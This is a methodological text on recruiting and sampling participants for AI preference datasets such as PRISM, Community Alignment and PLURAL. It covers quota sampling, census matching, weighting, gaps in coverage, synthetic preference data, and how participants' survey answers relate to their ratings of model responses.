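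DIVE, a later image-safety dataset by Rastogi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DICES, has almost three times as many items as the main DICES set and still has many judgements per item. Community Alignment makes a different compromise, with at least ten people answering each of its shared prompts. Ten people are too few to establish how opinion divides on one prompt, but the answers to thousands of such prompts can show which kinds of request divide people most.

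Aroyo and colleagues do not settle how many people should judge each conversation. Each added person helps less than the one before. Going from five people to 20 cuts the margin of error from 44 percentage points to 22, and going to 104 cuts it to ten. A team can look for its own stopping point in a pilot by having 50 or more people judge a few dozen conversations, then checking how small a random subset of those people can be before its verdicts start to change.

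## Recruiting by quota across countries

PRISM and Community Alignment both used quota sampling, recruiting people until each group reached a set number. Quotas are a quick way to avoid a sample that is nearly all young or all American, but they give much weaker guarantees than drawing people at random.

### Random samples and quota samples

In a random sample, researchers draw names from a list that covers the population, so they know each person's chance of selection. The usual formulas for margins of error rely on knowing that chance. In a quota sample, researchers accept volunteers in the order they sign up until each quota is full. If the quota is 50 men and 50 women, recruitment closes to men once 50 have joined, and nobody knows how likely any particular man was to see the study and sign up. The American Association for Public Opinion Research therefore warns, in *Sampling Methods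 for Political Polling* (2022), that quoting a margin of sampling error for such a survey may be misleading.

A quota sets how many people from a group take part, but not which ones. Suppose half the women over 55 in a country prefer religious condolences, and the other half are twice as likely to sign up for paid online tasks. A quota of 60 women over 55 will then include about 20 who prefer religious condolences, instead of 30. According to the textbook chapter *Non-probability sampling*, a quota sample is unbiased if either everyone in a group would give the same answer or everyone in it is equally likely to take part. Neither condition is realistic for preferences about chatbots.

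Pew Research Center (2023) checked six online surveys of US adults against government figures on 28 subjects, such as voting, health and work. The surveys that used volunteer panels had about twice the average error of those that used randomly recruited panels. But many people invited at random refuse to take part. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection is no longer a reliable sign of an accurate survey, though they work for a firm that sells both kinds of survey. Most people invited at random to a 70-minute session like PRISM's would probably decline, and those who accepted would be a self-selected group too.

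### What a census match guarantees

A census-matched sample is a quota sample in which chosen traits appear in the same proportions as in the census. Prolific, the panel PRISM used, still offers these samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States, with a minimum of 300 people. The standard version combines five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic categories into 50 subgroups. Prolific gives each subgroup at least one place and allocates the rest in proportion to population. If places are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can open them to people of any age.

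Prolific reports that most samples end up at least 95% accurate, measured as the share of demographic requirements that participants meet. A sample of 300 has 900 requirements, three per person, so it could be 95% accurate with 45 people of the wrong age. These errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, since places for older people are among the slowest to fill.

A sample that matches a country's population on age and sex can still differ from it in other ways. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares 1,510 Americans from a Prolific "Representative Sample" with 1,099 recruited through Ipsos and other panels, all given the same survey in late 2024. The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex, but 51% had a bachelor's degree or more, compared with 39% of the Ipsos sample. The Prolific sample was also more liberal, and 64% had talked with an AI or robot, compared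 with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

The samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. Differences in age, income, politics and exposure to AI didn't reliably explain the gaps, so weighting on those traits would probably not have closed them. The Ipsos sample also used quotas, so it isn't a perfect standard, but it was closer to the census on income and matched it on more traits. A team that studies preferences about AI should be especially wary of a panel whose members use AI much more than other people.

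### PRISM's 33 studies

Outside the United States and the United Kingdom, where Prolific had no matched samples, Kirk and colleagues had to set their own quotas.

About 70% of the eligible people on Prolific lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. All the eligible Africans lived in South Africa, and Portugal, Germany and Poland supplied nearly half of the eligible people in continental Europe and Ireland. A single study open to everyone would have drawn most of its participants from these large national pools. The researchers therefore ran 33 studies: one each for the United States and the United Kingdom, 30 for other countries, and one for the few eligible people in Asia outside Israel. They spread the places across world regions and capped each country outside the matched US and UK samples at 100.

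The quotas gave eligible people very different chances of taking part in PRISM, depending on their country. New Zealand had 389 eligible people and supplied 77 participants, while Portugal had 3,284 and supplied seven. An eligible New Zealander was about 90 times as likely to take part as an eligible Portuguese person.

The researchers balanced 25 of the studies by gender. Several others had too few active people to do this without risking their privacy. Without balancing, the gender mix on an open panel can become badly skewed. After a video about Prolific spread on TikTok, the company offered to refund its fees for studies in which fewer than a quarter of participants were male, according to *We recently went viral on TikTok*.

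To join, people had to be fluent in English and live in the country where they were born. The second rule was meant to keep expatriates from representing a country's residents. It excluded only about 10% of fluent English speakers across all of Prolific, but it cut the pool for the Asian study from 196 people to 32. The rule worked imperfectly because some Prolific profiles were wrong or out of date. In PRISM's own survey, 179 participants (12%) reported different countries of birth and residence, and the researchers kept them.

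These 179 people account for much of PRISM's apparent breadth. Of the 75 countries of birth, 40 had no participants living in them. The 19 participants born in Nigeria and the nine born in India all lived elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues had designed the screen to avoid relying on emigrants, though someone who left Nigeria may still have valuable views about it. PRISM's 38 countries of residence are the better measure of where its participants were.

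### Repairing the matched samples

The two matched samples grew to 386 people in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom, but neither fully matched the census. The interruptions that let extra people in disturbed the quotas, and Prolific gave some slow-filling places to other groups. Prolific didn't match combinations of traits at the time, so a sample could have the right number of women and of older people but too few older women.

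Kirk and colleagues corrected the samples afterwards. They first excluded people who had withheld demographic details, those without a balanced set of conversations, and non-binary participants, whom the census figures didn't cover. This left 283 people in the United Kingdom and 297 in the United States. For each combination of age, gender and ethnicity, they worked out how many people a sample of 300 would contain if it matched the census. They then picked that many at random, or took everyone if there were too few.

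The final subsets contain 243 people in the United Kingdom and 230 in the United States, or 65% of the original participants. Their demographic shares are within about seven percentage points of the census. The British subset still has too few people over 65, and the American one has too many white people. Kirk and colleagues also warn that a smaller sample may be less representative on traits nobody checked.

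### Community Alignment's two waves

Meta gave demographic targets for each country to the company that recruited its participants. The targets for age, gender and education were based on the country's users of generative AI. Meta had no figures on the ethnicity of those users, so it relied on the census or the best substitute.

The first wave missed the targets badly. The company could usually invite the right mix of people, but not all of them did the work. Participants over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by live video call, and many finished late or not at all. Having to read instructions and write explanations in English probably made it harder to recruit people with less education.

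Even after the second wave, which Meta aimed at these gaps, 69% of participants in India were men, compared with 50% to 56% in the other four countries. A team that uses a recruitment company should set its quotas for completed work, because a balanced list of invitations can still produce an unbalanced dataset. It should also test the software with older people before recruitment starts.

### Matching AI users or all adults

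Meta's targets made Community Alignment younger than the adult population. People aged 55 or over make up 18% of the balanced US subset but 38% of American adults. The 18% figure is within five points of Meta's target, so the target was at most about 23%.

There is a reasonable case for matching the sample to a chatbot's current users, since they are the people it serves and their experience may help them judge its responses. If the aim is to choose a default style for those users, the preferences of people who never use the chatbot matter less.

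But the user population changes quickly, so a target based on it soon goes out of date. Some people may also avoid chatbots because the responses don't suit them, so a dataset of users could leave out the preferences a developer most needs to learn. AI can affect non-users too, for example when their employer or doctor relies on it. In their earlier YouGov survey, Zhang and colleagues matched the sample to all adults, which is the better choice for claims about what people in a country prefer.

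Matching the census on age, gender and ethnicity wouldn't ensure that a dataset includes people who don't use AI, because online panels attract people who are comfortable with technology. PRISM set no target for AI use, and 77% of its participants had used a chatbot directly by the end of 2023. The safest plan is to recruit from all adults, ask about AI use, and set a quota for people with little or no experience of it. Non-users can't be recovered from a dataset that left them out, so it is better to include them and let researchers interested only in users filter the data.

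### How the citizens' assembly algorithm works

After the second wave, Zhang and colleagues picked a balanced subset in each country, using an algorithm from *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people who discuss a public question and make recommendations. Organisers typically invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form a pool that often has too many graduates. From this pool, the organisers need to choose a panel that meets quotas, such as 19 to 21 women out of 40, while giving every volunteer as fair a chance as possible.

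Selecting a panel that meets every quota is difficult because each person counts towards several quotas at once. Older methods picked people one by one and tried to avoid choices that would break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel but didn't control anyone's chance of selection. In one real case with 312 volunteers for 35 places, one of these methods gave at least one person a chance of 0.32% or less, compared with 11.2% if everyone had had an equal chance.

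The newer algorithm chooses between complete panels:

1. It finds some panels that meet every quota.
2. It gives each panel a probability, so that people's chances of selection are as equal as possible. A person's chance is the total probability of the panels that include them.
3. It looks for another valid panel that would make the chances more equal. If there is one, it adds the panel and repeats step 2.
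4. When no further panel would help, it draws one of the panels at random, using the probabilities.

There are usually far too many valid panels to list, but Flanigan and colleagues proved that a small set of them is enough to reach the fairest result. In LEXIMIN, the version they released for general use, "as equal as possible" means maximising the lowest chance, then the second lowest, and so on. For the 312 volunteers, this raised the lowest chance to 6.7%. It couldn't reach 11.2% because the quotas required the algorithm to favour people from groups with few volunteers.

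According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), LEXIMIN raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones, which gives volunteers a reason to lie about their traits. This matters less for a preference dataset if selection happens after participants have finished and been paid. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the choice of panel as random as the quotas allow.

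The released subset of Community Alignment is only one of many that would have met the quotas. Anyone who relies on a result from it could draw several other balanced subsets from the full data and check whether the result holds.

### Dropping people or weighting them

Balancing the Indian sample removed about half the men. India had about 822 men and 359 women among its 1,192 participants. The balanced subset of 775 people kept nearly all the women (about 349, or 45% of the subset) but only 418 men (54%). The shortage of women limited the subset's size. Zhang and colleagues allowed it to miss its targets by up to five percentage points, so the share of women could be no lower than 45%. Women also make up only 45% of the balanced subset in the other four countries.

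Weighting is the alternative, and it keeps everyone. To weight India's participants to half men and half women, each man counts as 0.50/0.69, or about 0.72 of a person, and each woman as 0.50/0.31, or about 1.61. (For simplicity, this treats the few people who gave another answer or none as women.) Unequal weights make estimates less precise. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision, is

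(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

and comes to about 1,020 here.

| Method, for India | People kept | Effective size | Traits balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to 50% men and 50% women | 1,192 | 1,020 | Gender |
| Drop men at random until the numbers are equal | 740 | 740 | Gender |
| Balanced subset | 775 | 775 | Age, gender and ethnicity, each within five points |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, where weighting is clearly more efficient. The balanced subset does more because it corrects age, gender and ethnicity, but weighting could correct all three as well. If these traits were unrelated among the participants, weighting gender to 50/50 and age and ethnicity to their shares in the balanced subset would give an effective size of about 980. The real figure could be lower if, for example, there were very few older women, because each would need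 a large weight and the estimates would depend heavily on a handful of people.

The subset is more convenient than weights because researchers can use it directly in ordinary analysis or training software, whereas they have to apply weights in every calculation, including the training objective. But the subset leaves out 417 people in India whose work Meta had already paid for. A dataset's creators can release both weights for the full sample and a ready-made subset.

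Either method balances the participants but not their comparisons, and some participants completed far more comparisons than others. If men in a balanced subset completed more than women, a model trained on all the comparisons would still learn mostly from men. The remedy is to divide each person's weight by the number of comparisons they made, or to cap the number each person contributes.

### What the subsets do not match

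Meta originally wanted to balance education as well, but it was the hardest trait to control, and Zhang and colleagues gave up on matching it. Most participants in every country had completed post-secondary education, and balancing the other traits made little difference except in India.

| Country | All participants | Balanced subset | Completed post-secondary education, all | Completed post-secondary education, subset |
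|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 74% | 73% |
| France | 505 | 225 | 77% | 79% |
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 82% | 74% |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 75% | 71% |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 77% | 77% |

None of the five countries has such a high share of graduates among its adults. Some of the gap may arise because Meta was trying to match AI users, who are more educated. Still, a preference for long or technical responses in this data could reflect the tastes of graduates more than those of the country as a whole. PRISM's matched samples don't control for education either.

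The samples are also not matched on political orientation. In the balanced US subset, 34% of people describe themselves as left-leaning and 15% as right-leaning. The figures for all US participants were 33% and 17%, so balancing age, gender and ethnicity made the political imbalance slightly worse. In India, the two groups are nearly equal in size. Prolific now offers US and UK samples matched on age, sex and political affiliation, which would suit a dataset about political topics better than its standard samples. Prolific doesn't yet match on education but plans to.

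The YouGov survey matched education across the same five countries, so this is possible at least for a short survey. Community Alignment required much more work and some knowledge of English. To recruit people with less schooling, a team may need to translate its instructions and hire reviewers who can check written explanations in each language, as well as set a quota for education.

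## Finding out who was missed

Quotas control only the traits a team thought to include, and only among people it could reach. To find out who is missing, the team has to audit the finished sample by comparing the participants with the population it wants the dataset to serve. It should then work out why each group is missing, because a better quota will close some gaps, but others would remain however long recruitment went on.

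### PRISM beyond its country count

PRISM's totals of 75 countries of birth and 38 of residence both seem one too high. In their detailed breakdown, Kirk and colleagues name 74 countries and territories of birth and 37 of residence, so they probably counted "Prefer not to say" as a country.

A count of countries also gives the one participant in Iceland as much weight as the 386 in the United States. A better measure is the effective number of countries, 1/Σp², where p is each country's share of the participants. It equals the actual number when all the shares are the same, and is lower when a few countries have most of the participants. By residence, PRISM's effective number is 7.4 and Community Alignment's is 4.5, so PRISM's lead is much smaller by this measure than by the raw count.

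Regional labels can hide the same problem. Outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, nearly all of PRISM's participants lived in six countries:

| Region | Participants living there | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 133 | Mexico 67, Chile 65, Uruguay 1 |
| Africa | 88 | South Africa 86, Lesotho 1, Tanzania 1 |
| Middle East | 61 | Israel 61 |
| Rest of Asia | 18 | Japan 11, South Korea 7 |

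Nobody in PRISM lived in India, China, Nigeria, Indonesia or Brazil. Kirk and colleagues usually group participants by birthplace, which makes the regions look more varied but includes people who have emigrated. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 came from South Africa, and the other 27 had all left the countries where they were born.

Only 31 of PRISM's 1,500 participants were Muslim, although Muslims make up about a quarter of the world's population. Twelve were Buddhist and five were Hindu. With only 31 Muslims, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 18 percentage points, so researchers can learn very little from PRISM about what Muslims want from a chatbot. About 59% of participants had a university degree, and only 43 (3%) hadn't finished secondary school.

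### Community Alignment beyond its balanced subsets

Community Alignment had more than a thousand participants in India, but 74% of them were under 35 and only about 50 were 55 or older. Across all five countries, about 270 participants (8%) were 55 or older, and about 470 (13%) had no education beyond secondary school, only 33 of them in France.

Choosing a balanced subset can't fill such gaps, because it can only remove people. The French and Italian subsets kept nearly everyone aged 55 or over, about 39 people in France and 47 in Italy, but the share of older people still fell more than five percentage points short of Zhang and colleagues' targets in both countries.

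Language is a less visible gap. Participants in India worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better, but even the Hindi speakers had to read instructions and write explanations in English. Zhang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent places where people don't speak English. They also balanced the Indian subset between Indo-Aryan and Dravidian participants. About 310 participants were in the Dravidian category, but none of them could take part in a Dravidian language such as Tamil or Telugu. The subset therefore has roughly the intended share of Dravidian people but leaves out those who speak neither Hindi nor English.

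Some gaps are impossible to check because nobody recorded the relevant trait. Community Alignment has no information on where in India its participants live. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) shows why this could matter. It describes a collection of chatbot conversations in Indian languages whose contributors came mostly from Karnataka, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu, with few from the north-eastern states. Withheld answers cause a similar problem. In Community Alignment, 18% of US participants didn't give their ethnicity, so the 7% who reported being Hispanic or Latino may understate the group's real share.

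### Tracing each gap to its cause

People face several barriers to appearing in these datasets, and the first is internet access. The International Telecommunication Union, or ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet, or 76% of the world's population, which leaves about 2 billion offline. Wang (2026) reports in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, a news article on the same figures, that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income ones. The rate is 82% in towns and cities and 63% in rural areas, and it is 79% for men and 74% for women.

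The panel is a likelier cause of PRISM's largest gaps than internet access. Hundreds of millions of people in India and China were online in 2023, yet nobody in either country took part. Of the 37 countries where PRISM's participants lived, 33 belong to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Of the other four, only South Africa had more than one participant, and all the panel's eligible African members lived there. A panel also needs a lawful and practical way to pay its members, so people can't join from a country where it has none, however good their internet connection is.

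Panels expand over time, and in 2026 Agarwal and colleagues used Prolific to recruit people in India and Brazil, though they couldn't find enough in Malaysia or Zimbabwe. But wider coverage doesn't make panel members typical of their countries. The people they recruited were disproportionately young and male. Panel members' experience of AI differs too, as the comparison of Prolific and Ipsos samples in the United States showed. Some of PRISM's participants reported that they had come across language models in other paid studies, so taking part in research may make panel members less like everyone else.

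The task itself can also exclude people. PRISM's software didn't work on phones, which excluded anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Participants could write in any language, but the instructions were in English and recruitment was limited to fluent English speakers. About 150 participants lived in Mexico, Chile, Uruguay or Spain, yet software identified only 0.5% of participants' texts as Spanish. To get conversations in other languages, a team has to recruit and instruct people in those languages, not just allow their use.

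Both datasets also required people to read long responses and write their own messages, which is hard for adults with limited literacy. These barriers compound. Suppose that 32% of a country's people use the internet, a quarter of those have a computer, and a third of those with a computer speak fluent English. Only 2.7% of the population could then take part in a study like PRISM. They would probably be richer, more urban and more educated than the rest of the country, and a quota for age or gender wouldn't correct that.

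Other people start the task but don't finish it, as happened with many of Meta's participants over 55 and perhaps with Indian women. Quality checks can also remove some groups more than others. Zhang and colleagues dropped more than 350 participants who repeatedly failed checks, some of which relied on explanations written in English. If people with weaker English failed more often, the checks would have made the dataset less diverse. Publishing the demographics of those removed would let others check whether this happened.

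| Cause of the gap | What to check | Will a quota fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | National figures by income, age and region | No. Collect data by telephone or in person |
| The panel has few or no members in the group | The number of eligible people | No. Find another panel or a local partner |
| Participants need a computer | How many people have only a phone | No. Make the software work on phones |
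| Language or literacy | What participants must read and write | No. Translate the task or use speech |
| The team offered too few places | Whether many eligible people went uninvited | Yes |
| People start but don't finish | Completed work by group | Partly, if the team also gives practical help |
| People don't want to take part | Refusals by group, and reasons for them | Partly. Better pay or a trusted local organisation may help |

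The quickest check is the size of the pool of eligible people. PRISM barely used its large pool in Portugal, so a larger quota would have solved the problem there. Even if all 32 eligible people in Asia outside Israel had taken part, the margin of error would still have been about 17 points. Relaxing the rule about country of birth would have helped, but no quota could have brought in participants in India or China.

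### Recruiting through communities

Local organisations can reach people whom panels miss and who may distrust a technology company. In the STELA project (Bergman and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2024), researchers held discussions with four historically under-represented groups in the United States about how AI systems should respond. Participants could explain their concerns and react to each other's, so the method can reveal reasons and harms that a slider rating would miss, but it is less suited to producing thousands of comparisons. Kirk and colleagues note that people may reach different conclusions in a group than they would alone, so a team shouldn't substitute a group's conclusions for individual ratings.

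*The Uli Dataset* (2023) had online comments labelled by people with direct knowledge of online abuse in India. Most of the 16 participants were active in gender and sexuality research or activism, and the group included people who identified as Dalit (a group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy), transgender or Muslim. All but one, who asked for anonymity, are co-authors of the paper. Census quotas wouldn't have selected for this experience, but most of the participants came from large cities such as Delhi and Chennai, so the project did less to include rural people.

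Three people from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender. Between them they knew Hausa, Yoruba, Kikuyu, Luo, Bengali and several other languages that neither PRISM nor Community Alignment covers. The work took each person only 10 to 12 hours, which suggests that small local teams are a practical way to include more languages. However, three people can't represent Nigeria, and *GENDIS* acknowledges that its groups were too small to link disagreements to demographics.

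A team building a preference dataset could ask community groups to write prompts, check translations and identify harmful responses, then recruit more people from the same communities to compare responses. The team should still record how each person joined, because members of an activist group may know a lot about their community's problems but have different tastes from most people in it.

### Reaching people online, by phone and in person

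The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys in which people from dozens of countries say how they use AI and what they want from it. Regular surveys like these are good for noticing changes in opinion and finding countries that deserve closer study. But each country has few participants, and people who are offline can't take part. Answers about AI in general are also stated preferences, so a developer still needs people to compare responses to learn which ones they choose.

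Telephones reach more people than the internet does. Wang reports that 84% of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone. In low-income countries 57% do, compared with 32% who use the internet, but that still leaves out more than two in five. Speech would also help people who can't read easily or who rarely write the language they speak.

A PRISM session would work badly over the phone, however. An opening turn contains about 330 words of candidate responses, which would take over two minutes to read aloud, and the listener would have to remember up to four responses. Two responses of about 30 words each would be more realistic. Responses this short would not reveal preferences about detail and structure, so a team should first give both the original and the phone version to people who can do either, and check whether they choose similarly in both.

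Face-to-face interviews can reach people without a phone, and an interviewer can explain the task or read responses aloud. The Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, shows that this can be done on a large scale. Trained interviewers questioned nationally representative samples, typically of at least 1,200 people per country, and the 2017–2022 round covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Interviewing is much slower and more expensive than using a panel, and people may be less frank about religion or sex with a stranger in the room. For a group with no internet access, though, it may be the only way to collect preferences without an intermediary. A team could start with a few hundred interviews in one poorly covered region and check whether the answers differ from those of panel members in the same country.

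### Turning survey answers into preferences

Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid this expense by using interviews that had already taken place. Their dataset, PLURAL, which they released in July 2026, has about 500,000 synthetic examples for 20 countries. PRISM had no residents in 11 of these, including China, India, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The method has three main steps:

1. The researchers sorted the Integrated Values Survey into 59 groups of questions and kept the 41 that deal with how people ought to live. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as attendance at religious services.
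2. They drew 100 respondents from each country, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.
3. For each respondent and group of questions, a language model read the person's answers and demographics and wrote five everyday dilemmas. Each came with a response the person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject. A second step expanded the responses to the length of a normal chatbot answer.

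If a respondent values family far above leisure, for example, the resulting question might be about cancelling a holiday to care for a parent. The procedure as described gives at most 2,000 × 41 × 5 = 410,000 examples, somewhat fewer than the reported total. Either way, the examples contain the opinions of only 2,000 people. Writing more dilemmas from the same answers adds variety for training but no new evidence about what anyone thinks. With 100 respondents per country, the margin of error on a single survey question is still about ten percentage points.

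The first test was whether the synthetic data kept the differences between countries. A statistical model identified respondents' countries from their survey answers 89.4% of the time. The same kind of model was right 78% of the time using the PLURAL examples, so most of the information survived. The variety of views within each country also stayed close to the original.

Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate version of a small Llama model for each of the five countries. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas linked to GLOBE, a separate study of cultural values in 62 societies, and had another language model score the responses. Training on PLURAL reduced the gap between the scores and the national GLOBE figures by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). In a separate comparison for India, examples written from invented personas reduced the gap by 7.0%, while the same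 number written from survey answers reduced it by 18.1%. GLOBE surveyed middle managers, though, so its figures are an imperfect target for a whole country.

In a blind test, people in India, Brazil and Japan compared PLURAL-trained models with the original. The probability of choosing the PLURAL model was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result wasn't statistically significant. Against models trained on Community Alignment, it was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil. The 36 prompts were those on which the models' automated scores differed most, so the contrast would probably be smaller in ordinary use. People were also asked which response was more typical of their country's values, not which one they preferred, so this was a fair test of whether a model can imitate a national average but not of whether people would like using it.

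The trained models also remained much more alike than the countries they were supposed to represent, keeping only about 18% of the variation between countries. Simpler training on the preferred responses alone kept 30%. Much of the lost variation was therefore due to the training method, and better methods might make more use of the data.

### Why simulated people are not participants

*The illusion of artificial inclusion* (Agnew et al., 2024) argues that replacing research participants with AI conflicts with the purposes of involving people, which include representing them, including them in decisions and understanding their lives. A simulated Nigerian can't refuse to take part, point out that a question makes no sense, or raise a problem the researchers hadn't considered.

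PLURAL is less open to this objection than a dataset of invented people, because each example starts from a real person's answers. Its respondents also come from better national samples than PRISM or Community Alignment could recruit. But they answered a survey about their values and never saw the responses that PLURAL records them as preferring. A devout person may want religious advice about marriage but none about a tax return. The language model has to guess when the person would want such advice, and it may rely on a stereotype. All the examples are also in English, so PLURAL doesn't fill the language gaps in the other datasets.

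The guesses are also hardest to check in the places where they are most needed. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't run their human test in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few people there. A team that uses synthetic preferences for a missing group should therefore have at least a few real members judge the same prompts, recruiting them through local partners if necessary. It should also label the synthetic examples clearly and leave them out of its count of participants. The synthetic examples can still help the team choose prompts and candidate responses that people are likely to disagree about, before it pays anyone to judge them.

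## Linking each participant's survey to their conversations

In PRISM, every rating carries an identifier that leads to the survey answers of the person who gave it.

Linking surveys to conversations lets researchers tell whether a result comes from the models or from the people rating them. PRISM ranked models differently from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM, while a small open model called zephyr-7b did much better. Kirk and colleagues could look for causes because they knew who had given each rating and in what kind of conversation. They found that zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not when participants could choose any topic, so PRISM's emphasis on controversy may explain part of the difference. Location mattered too. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United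 States than overall. The models date from 2023, but the same checks would work on newer ones.

Identifiers also let researchers adjust for people who rate everything generously, adapt a model to one person, and contact the same people again, as Kirk and colleagues did two years later for *PRISM-X*. Most importantly here, they let researchers compare a person's survey answers with their later choices. But a detailed profile also makes it easier to work out who someone is.

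### The parts of PRISM's survey

The survey begins with questions about participants' use of AI. About 61% were somewhat familiar with language models, 28% were very familiar and 10% were not familiar at all. Of the 1,253 who had used one, 49% had used it for research and 37% for professional work. Blank answers can distort these figures when the data are reused. PRISM's codebook appears to count the 247 people who never saw the question about uses as having ticked every use, which would raise the figure for research to 58%.

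Participants also wrote two to five sentences of instructions for an ideal AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49%, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to include unpopular views. They also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human and how strict its safety restrictions should be. Many set conditions that a choice between two responses can't express, such as what the AI should do by default and what it should do only on request.

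These percentages are rough, because two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The median participant spent just 13 minutes on the whole survey. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat the answers as what came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it.

For the importance ratings, participants used sliders to show how strongly they agreed with eight statements, such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". In addition, 332 people used a box to describe other behaviours. Some asked for brevity or for an AI that would challenge their opinions, and others complained about censorship.

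In the self-description, participants wrote about their values and guiding principles. Honesty, hard work and empathy were common answers. The question suggested thinking of values to teach children or qualities to look for in friends, which may have encouraged these answers.

The demographic questions covered age, gender, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words. Kirk and colleagues didn't ask about political orientation or income, so nobody can directly test whether left-wing and right-wing participants preferred different responses to the many political prompts.

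### How the files fit together

PRISM's creators released the data as three main files. This invented record shows how they connect:

| File | One row for each | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Survey (1,500 rows) | Participant | User 417: aged 55 to 64, lives in Chile, Christian; importance of an AI reflecting own values: 82 |
| Conversations (8,011 rows) | Conversation | Conversation 2203, user 417: controversial topic; opens with "Should schools teach religion?"; importance of own values in choosing the favourite response: 90 |
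| Utterances (68,371 rows) | Rated response | Response 19004, conversation 2203, user 417: opening turn, model B, rating 88, chosen |

A researcher can start from the rating of 88, use the conversation number to find the topic and the reason for the choice, and then use the user number to find the participant's survey. Doing this for every rating would show whether people who want an AI to reflect their values tend to rate model B higher than other people do.

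Joining the files repeats each person's survey answers beside every response that person rated, about 49 times on average. Averaging a survey answer across the joined table therefore gives more weight to people who rated more responses. It also leaves out the 104 people who completed the survey but held no conversations.

### Stated importance and reasons for choosing

After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite response from the opening turn had performed on seven of the eight behaviours, then how much each behaviour had mattered in choosing it. Kirk and colleagues left out personalisation because none of the models was personalised.

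| Behaviour | Stated importance (mean) | Standard deviation | Importance in choosing (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89 | 14 | 83 |
| Factual and informative | 89 | 16 | 79 |
| Well written and coherent | 87 | 16 | 83 |
| Safe | 80 | 25 | 72 |
| Summarises several viewpoints | 76 | 20 | 66 |
| Creative and inspiring | 70 | 22 | 62 |
| Learns from conversations and feels personalised | 68 | 25 | Not asked |
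| Reflects my values or culture | 54 | 26 | 67 |

Nearly everyone wanted an AI to be helpful and factual and to write well. Participants were much more divided on whether it should reflect the user's values, and their answers formed almost a bell curve. This matters for pluralistic alignment because some people may not want a chatbot that adapts to their values.

Values seem to have mattered more in people's actual choices (mean 67) than the survey suggested (mean 54). However, participants could mark a behaviour as not applicable, and they did so for values in 21% of conversations with no set topic, which removed many cases where values hardly mattered. Most of the other conversations were designed to be about values or controversy.

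The averages across participants also don't show whether each person answered consistently. Kirk and colleagues averaged each person's ratings across conversations and compared them with that person's survey answers. The correlations were weak. For example, people who called creativity important in the survey were not much more likely to give it as a reason for choosing a response.

By contrast, the two ratings participants gave after a conversation usually agreed closely. If they thought a response was creative, they tended to say they had chosen it for its creativity. Safety was the exception, probably because people can notice that a response is safe without choosing it for that reason.

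### Explanations for the weak correlation

Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations. People may find it hard to describe their preferences in general terms, or may give answers they think researchers want. Someone who cares about safety may never have a conversation where it comes up, or may find none of the responses safe. Participants also had to keep talking to the model they rated highest, so some may have given a provocative one the top rating because they expected a more interesting conversation. PRISM has no measure of how often this happened.

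Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested some of these explanations in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using 29,347 responses from PRISM's opening turns. They compared responses to the same prompt, rated by the same person, so differences in topic or in how generously people rate couldn't explain the results. They then checked whether people who gave a behaviour higher priority in the survey also rewarded it more in their ratings.

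Chen and colleagues found that the link between participants' stated priorities and their ratings of models depended on how the researchers measured the models' behaviour. Stated priorities made almost no difference on average when they used features of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases as a sign of safety. A relationship appeared when they used other participants' opinions of how well each model performed. For example, people who gave creativity a high priority tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. This relationship disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong behaviour.

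Survey answers contain only a little information about what people reward. Giving a behaviour a priority one standard deviation higher in the survey was associated with about 0.9 extra rating points for that behaviour, while the typical gap between the best and worst response in a conversation was 52 points.

The choice of models probably weakened the relationship further. Models that participants rated highly on one behaviour usually scored highly on the others too, with an average correlation of 0.92, so someone who cared most about creativity and someone who cared most about facts would often have had reason to pick the same response. Part of this correlation may be a halo effect, in which people who like a response rate everything about it highly. Even so, a survey can't predict how people make trade-offs if the responses they choose between rarely require any.

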